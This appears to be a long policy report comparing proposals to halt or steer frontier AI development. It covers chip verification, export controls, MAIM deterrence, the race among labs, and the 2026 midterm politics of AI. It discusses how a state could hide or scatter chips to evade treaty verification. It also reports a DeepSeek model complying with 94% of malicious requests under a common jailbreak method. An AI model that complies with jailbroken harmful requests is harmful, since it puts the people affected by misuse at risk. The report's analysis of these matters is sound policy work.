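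Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and developers would publish their training code and methods but keep their models' weights secret. To discourage cheating, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend these sites. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own equipment as it left, and both would fall back on a smaller stockpile agreed in advance. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Unlike MIRI's last resort, this would not require bombing. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting the thousands of Chinese data centres the plan requires.

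Plan A rejects a long freeze mainly because any deal would probably decay. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a Plan A co-author, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. A constant risk would be about 7% a year, and a deal would have only an 18% chance of lasting 25 years intact. The estimate is a guess, and an agreement might become more stable as governments got used to it. Still, anyone who wants a halt lasting decades has to explain why it would outlive most political arrangements between rivals.

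Plan A is vaguer about how countries would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make computing visible but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. American regulators might judge a new model safe, for example, while Chinese regulators did not. The Plan A team replied that countries would have to handle such cases as they arose, and that this would still be better than the current situation. A halt needs fewer such decisions. Under MIRI's draft, the existing limit stays in place if the two countries disagree.

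### Counting chips and checking what they do

Both designs depend on controlling chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could count new chips at a small number of factories and track each one to a declared data centre.

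Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others can probably be traced too, but on the order of a million may remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, so a chip's owner is often known when its location is not.

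Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing. The simplest check is to switch them off and make sure they stay off. If the chips are left running, slow cables between them would allow a company to serve customers but not to train a large model, because training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Meters outside the chips can also record power use and network traffic.

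Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. Suppose a company reports that it used its chips all day Tuesday to train a permitted model, and provides saved copies of the model from the start and end of the day. Inspectors pick an hour without announcing it in advance, rerun the same code on the same data, and compare the results. If the results do not match, or if the declared job would have kept the chips busy for only half the day, the company would have to explain the discrepancy.

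Reruns could expose trade secrets. MIRI's draft would keep the company's code and data at the site, log everyone who looked at them, and forbid inspectors to take any data away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also discusses machines whose hardware and code both sides have verified. Military data centres are harder to check. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, which may be the only way to get generals to agree, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so there.

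Plan A avoids some of the secrecy problem by making companies publish their methods, but cheaters can read them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a covert project could use 38% of all progress under full publication, compared with 7% if researchers worked in strict isolation.

Much of this technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop in-chip controls that could resist a capable state, so people and cameras would have to do the monitoring at first. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is less hopeful, and notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Money is a smaller obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with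 a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1% more. The American think tank IFP recommends building one fully verifiable data centre, which would test these estimates without waiting for a treaty.

### How visible 100,000 chips would be

Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s. Each chip alone draws 0.7 kilowatts, but Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip. Cooling adds another 10%, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The site would therefore need 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts. The difference hardly affects how easy the site is to find.

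The table applies the 1.4-kilowatt figure to smaller sites and gives the time that Scher and colleagues say each would take to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach the limit | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Transmission lines, substations and a very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
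| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Almost nothing |

At 140 megawatts, the site would be about 14 times the size of a 10-megawatt data centre, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect. That threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

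Finding a large building does not prove that anyone is training AI in it. Aluminium smelters use as much electricity as AI data centres, and some cryptocurrency mines in the United States draw up to 500 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because AI chips run constantly. They add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, so someone would still have to go inside to check.

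A government could also disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult but cannot rule it out. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague (2026) examines one possible hiding place and notes that nobody has established whether underwater sites could be large enough to train frontier models.

The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That share of 20.2 million chips is about 101,000, almost exactly the size of this example. The team does not treat such a project as an immediate disaster, because the monitored data centres would have about 200 times as much computing power. Alexander reports that a covert project with three times that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The forecast could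 be badly wrong if somebody found a much more efficient way to train AI.

### What shrinks the number of chips

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. The site would then draw about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of about seven.

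The same trend makes a fixed limit on training less effective over time. If it continued for a little over four years, a developer working within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs.

Scattering the chips has a similar effect. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same total power as the hidden data centre, but each would look like an ordinary commercial building. Today, slow connections between distant sites make training across them inefficient, and MIRI's draft forbids research that would solve this problem. Sales records, tax inspectors and whistleblowers would be more useful than satellites for finding small sites.

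Research is the hardest part to police, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and offer asylum to those who report violations. This might reveal a large project, but it would be much less likely to reveal three people working on an unfamiliar approach.

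Plan A slows algorithmic research but does not keep it secret. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that open publication could give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted severe penalties for spreading such knowledge, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another commenter argued that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could each use it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there were political support, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

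### One arms-control success and one failure

The START I treaty of 1991 shows that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. The two countries told each other where their weapons were, shared data from missile tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections within a few years. The successor treaty lasted until 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

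An AI halt would need stricter verification than START I did. START I let each side deploy up to 6,000 warheads, so hiding a few dozen would not have changed the balance of power. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful violation of an AI halt would be too many. Published research also makes advanced AI easier to build in secret every year, which is not true of warheads.

North Korea built nuclear weapons even though inspectors did their job. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, acting on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection over undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons.

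MIRI's withdrawal clause depends on the kind of cooperation that North Korea refused. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips first. Plan A's "continue" messages work without the violator's cooperation, because the rival only has to stop sending them. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches as an option for their own agreement. The switches would first have to be secure enough that owners could not bypass them and criminals could not trigger them.

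### Whether middle powers could begin

Both designs start with the United States and China. Some campaigners want middle powers, countries with influence but no frontier AI developer of their own, to act first. These countries cannot win the race but would suffer from a disaster, so they have more reason to want a halt than the United States or China does.

A few of them also have leverage. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling machines to countries outside the agreement, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix. MIRI's draft has a similar rule, under which members trade AI chips and chipmaking equipment with one another but normally not with outsiders. A coalition could adopt this rule before the great powers joined, and offer to supply them if they accepted inspections.

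The coalition would probably give in before the United States did, because the pressure would build slowly and the coalition would be exposed to American retaliation. Existing factories already have their machines, and the millions of chips in use will last for several years. ASML's machines contain American parts, South Korea relies on American military protection, and Alexander describes the chipmaking countries outside the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes".

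Middle powers could more easily do the preparatory work, such as negotiating a text, training inspectors and trying out monitoring equipment in their own data centres. If Chatham House is right that binding agreements will come only after a crisis, a system tested beforehand might save the United States and China a year or more of negotiation. MIRI's draft would let countries with special leverage over AI join its Executive Council, so middle powers with such leverage might also gain some say over the limits.

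### Power, lost benefits and timing

Critics of Plan A have compared its tracking of chips to a "global panopticon", according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The comparison is weak for chips, since hardly anyone owns $500,000 worth of them. It fits MIRI's draft better, because the draft would also require governments to watch researchers and punish forbidden work. Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers for this reason, and accepts that more knowledge will leak.

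Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. This assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts. The reply may therefore persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment, but it is not MIRI's main reason for a halt. It also does not address the position of other countries, which under the draft would have to accept limits that the United States and China set.

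A halt would give up whatever better AI could have done for medicine, science and living standards. MIRI's draft keeps existing models and specialised systems but accepts the rest of the loss. Plan A argues that most of the loss can be avoided, because models as able as top human experts would bring rapid growth and new cures in the 2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Mowshowitz considers the plan's economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks it could work with much slower growth.

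Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to halt AI development before dangerous models exist, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In their 2025 draft, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence very much. By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI was speeding up its own development. If he is right, an agreement that simply left today's models running would no longer stop AI from improving itself. Inspectors would need to tell a model doing forbidden research from one helping a customer write software, and the researchers do not know how hard that would be.

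Stopping early creates a danger if the deal later collapses, because developers could use all the chips that had accumulated in the meantime at once. Forethought calls this stockpile "dry tinder" and argues that its importance depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If AI is 99% likely to cause extinction anyway, a faster race after a breakdown could hardly make things worse, but a failed slowdown could raise a 10% risk substantially. MIRI's draft reduces this danger by letting the council cap chip production. Plan A calls for building more chips, so it depends on both countries destroying them when the deal ends.

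## Staying ahead and deterring rivals

Some people who fear superintelligence doubt that any agreement to stop it would hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People who accept this reasoning often conclude that the most careful party has to stay ahead.

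That party could be a company whose example encourages competitors to adopt better practices, or a country that uses part of its lead for safety work. Only the country needs to be ahead, because a company can set an example from second place.

### Leading by example

Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top". Amodei writes that a company shows a precaution is practical, and competitors then copy it because the research is public or because job candidates, customers and journalists start asking for it. He says the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

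When Anthropic assessed its safety policy in February 2026, it found that setting an example had partly worked. Other companies had adopted similar policies, and some had added filters against bioweapons. Anthropic had also hoped that each time a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen. The example spread precautions that a company could take alone, but it did not produce the joint action that Anthropic expected more dangerous models to require.

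Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, and says that all of them "succumb to the incentives". The same article reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. Customers may therefore reward a company for a principled stand, but they notice a public quarrel much more easily than a weak alignment test.

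Amodei accepts that a race to the top also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz counters that if a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place, the only benefit of leading is extra influence, which has to outweigh the harm of speeding up the whole field.

### What a lead can buy

A country that leads in AI can slow down to work on safety for a limited time without falling behind. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its rival continues at full speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in seven months. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival needs 14 months, during which the leader makes seven months' normal progress. Either way, the leader can give up seven months of normal progress for safety work before the rival catches up.

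This helps only if seven months is enough, and seven months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Using up the lead also gives up a large advantage. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead is about a threefold difference in time horizon (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2).

A developer can also lose its lead without using it. If a spy copied the weights of its best model, or another American company released an equally capable model for anyone to download, the lead in finished models would disappear at once. Distillation is slower but already shrinks the lead considerably. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

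Better defences could recover part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But when a customer uses a model to write software, the model's edits and commands remain visible. A competitor can collect them, run the code to see which ones worked, and train on those.

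IFP's figures also suggest that American developers could move half their compute from improving models to safety research and lose only about three months of their lead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about three months. This is a rough extrapolation, and the loss could be smaller because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules campaigners actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

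An American company that slowed down alone could fall behind an American competitor well before a Chinese one, so using the country's lead to slow down requires a law or an agreement that restrains all the American companies.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warns that in a close race, American and Chinese companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results in 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the figures come from outside tests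 and published records. They concern misuse and openness, and don't show whose models are better aligned.

### What the chip controls cover

Export controls on chips are the main means of protecting the American lead. Before November 2026, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But the controls did not cover remote use, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

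Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and that it treats a supplier as knowing of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to identify its customers.

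At the speeds that MIRI's researchers assume, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit rules out renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model. Because the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, a Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips at many unconnected sites and use them to serve customers and run small experiments.

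Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies. The same rule removed a control on exporting model weights, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced.

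Smuggling is the other way around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers, also diverted Nvidia chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the November rule as the Commerce Department's attempt to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

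Washington has also allowed some sales. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Ten Chinese companies received permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

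Beijing then blocked most of the deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said without explanation that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in the previous quarter.

### Whether the controls slow China

Chinese developers say that a lack of chips holds them back. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". It also cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that scarce compute limits Chinese developers, but attributes this to a shortage of capital as well as export controls. Lifting the controls would therefore not close the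 whole gap.

The controls may also have helped China's chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms stepped up work on their own processors after the first bans in 2022. American officials apparently concluded that selling H200s could slow this effort. Anthropic replies that China had launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls. Both accounts can be right, because an existing programme can grow faster once customers have no alternative.

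Beijing's refusal of the H200s complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that China's government will accept a shortage now to build up its own industry, so American controls are not the only cause of the shortage. It also suggests that selling older chips would not have kept China dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing was unwilling to allow it.

Chip controls may help China become self-sufficient in the 2030s, but how much that matters depends on when the decisive period for AI comes. Anthropic expects it by 2028, when Chinese chips will probably still be scarce. If the controls work until then, China's later self-sufficiency would matter little. For someone who expects powerful AI to take 15 years, the controls could be a mistake.

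China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing controls exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States build a commanding lead. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would endanger them all if it lost control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable such a project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has reason not to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists by default.

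The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

The nuclear comparison fails in one important respect. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack has clearly happened, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore be able to recognise a bid for dominance in progress.

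Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government project to build superintelligence would be easy to see by satellite. Satellites could probably spot the buildings, but the same data centre can serve customers by day and run automated AI research at night. Spies could learn more, but the people doing the work may not know when they have reached the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had difficulty judging whether it had met its own. If MAIM were already the default, Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold should have drawn a warning, but China's published complaints that autumn were mainly about other matters.

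The threat must also be credible. Suppose a state puts the probability that a rival's project will end in domination or disaster at q, and its own loss in that case at V. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, but would cause the state losses of C, including from any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if q × s × V is greater than C. If q is 10%, s is 50% and V is 100, the expected benefit is 5. That justifies a covert attack with expected losses of 1, but a missile strike with expected losses of 20 is worthwhile only if q is above 40%. By the time a government is that sure, the project may be nearly finished.

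There is some historical support for both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Somebody was willing to carry out that attack, but Iran went on enriching uranium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI development, not to stop it permanently.

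A country that wants to keep its lead has to protect its models from foreign spies, but this also weakens the threat behind MAIM by making covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data centre to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as normal construction, and that rivals could disrupt the work. They also suggest formal understandings not to build such defences, along with inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. MAIM would then depend on some of the same verification that they criticise a moratorium for lacking.

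### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an AI race also imply that racing is dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first, and the danger grows with the size of the advantage at stake.

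They also argue that a race raises the risk of losing control of the technology and would undermine liberal democracy. The second danger is easy to overlook when trying to keep democracies ahead. A superintelligence that could overpower any foreign army could also let whoever controlled it ignore voters and courts at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments weaken the claim that agreements must fail, but a state that would prefer to cooperate still needs evidence that its rival is cooperating too.

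A supporter of staying ahead can respond by dropping the first assumption. Anthropic writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it describes a continuing contest instead. A lead without a decisive prize would give China less reason to attack. But Anthropic also hopes for a lead that keeps growing and becomes "a powerful deterrent to aggression". At METR's latest doubling rate, a lead of 12 to 24 months would mean a tenfold to hundredfold difference in time horizon. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers would not accept a large disadvantage of this kind. A lead long enough to leave time for the safety work might also be long enough to provoke sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

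### Whether a leader would stop

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so nobody is using much of it that way. The company expects the lead to give democracies more influence over Beijing and time to set rules. Amodei's September proposal would use some of the lead to slow down, but Trump opposed it.

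Developers with a lead are strongly tempted to put off using it for safety work, because the lead seems most valuable when the technology is advancing fastest, which is also when safety work is most urgent. Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead, but the company itself judges whether it is. Some developers near the front paused for weeks in 2026, but this doesn't show that they would pause for a year.

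## Public pressure, elections and leaving the companies

The companies and governments that could slow AI development each have reasons to wait for somebody else to act first. Some campaigners conclude that experts and insiders have too little power to change this, and that voters, workers and courts will have to demand safety. A former member of Joe Biden's technology staff makes this case in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*. He helped develop Biden's executive order on AI but came to think that he and his colleagues had worked on policy without building political support for it. The public had not asked for the rules, and the second Trump administration quickly dismantled them.

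Before public pressure becomes law, people must worry about AI and care enough for it to affect their votes. Those votes must change who holds office or what officeholders will support. Politicians must then pass a law that deals with the danger.

### Many people worry, but few vote on it

Worry about AI was common before the accidents of 2026. In a 2025 Pew poll, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about 10% were more excited than concerned, with little difference between the parties (Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026)). In a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, only 32% of Americans were "confident" about AI, and 17% wanted greater use of it in everyday life (Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025)).

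Support for regulation hardly changed during 2026. In Annenberg's survey early in the year, 65% of adult citizens said the government had done too little. In October, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). The two polls asked different questions of different groups, but they give no sign that the summer's break-ins made regulation much more popular. Rodriguez reports, without naming the poll, that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

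Few voters treat AI as their top issue. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked AI tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

The NBC exit poll seems to contradict this, mostly because it asked a different kind of question. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A voter can call several issues major but can name only one as the most important. Cato says the exit-poll question covered AI and data centres together, so the results don't distinguish people who fear superintelligence from people who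 don't want a noisy data centre nearby.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. The researchers found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. The researchers do not list extinction among the reasons.

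Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which retells a Politico investigation, describes how safety campaigners turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centres. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. The new message brought AI into the election, but a candidate who won by opposing a local data centre has no clear mandate to regulate how companies train their models.

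### Two campaign groups and their results

Two networks of political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterms. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
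| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The industry's network won a larger share of its races mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. Both networks also did most of their work before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The number of winners is therefore a poor measure of how much influence either side had in November.

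Their most direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the fight angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, about three times what the network had spent against Bores.

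Public First helped elect two legislators who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Leading the Future, an opposing group, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This association does not show that the issue changed anyone's vote. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a Republican technology consultant who ranked the war with Iran and its effects at home among voters' top concerns. Local ballots are clearer evidence, because voters were deciding on data centres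 alone. They approved limits in 40 of 41 cases, according to Talking Points Memo, though Cato notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

### What the new Congress can do

From January, Democrats will control committees, hearings and subpoenas. National Law Review expects investigations to come first. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Congress is now much less likely to pass a law that overrides stronger state rules.

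New laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. Opponents can block a bill at any one of these points, so the industry's money can be effective even when most voters disagree with the industry. According to National Law Review, a comprehensive law may not be achievable before the 2028 election without a major AI incident. It also suggests that the Republicans' defeat could make some of them more willing to compromise.

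Courts can act without a majority in Congress. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Ynet reports that Pennsylvania's governor sued the chatbot company Character AI for posing as a medical professional and harming children. A draft federal bill, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Lawsuits like these can make companies more careful about the kinds of harm that have already happened, but they are a poor defence against a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to sue.

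### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. He worried about superintelligence but assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, but this did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom" (Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026)).

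Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found the company's safety work sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes it less likely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, the motive some critics see behind such warnings.

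Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Part of his explanation is that most people had come to oppose data centres that spring, so Coxon's audience was already suspicious of the industry. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true and false warnings alike, so the number of views does not make Coxon more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

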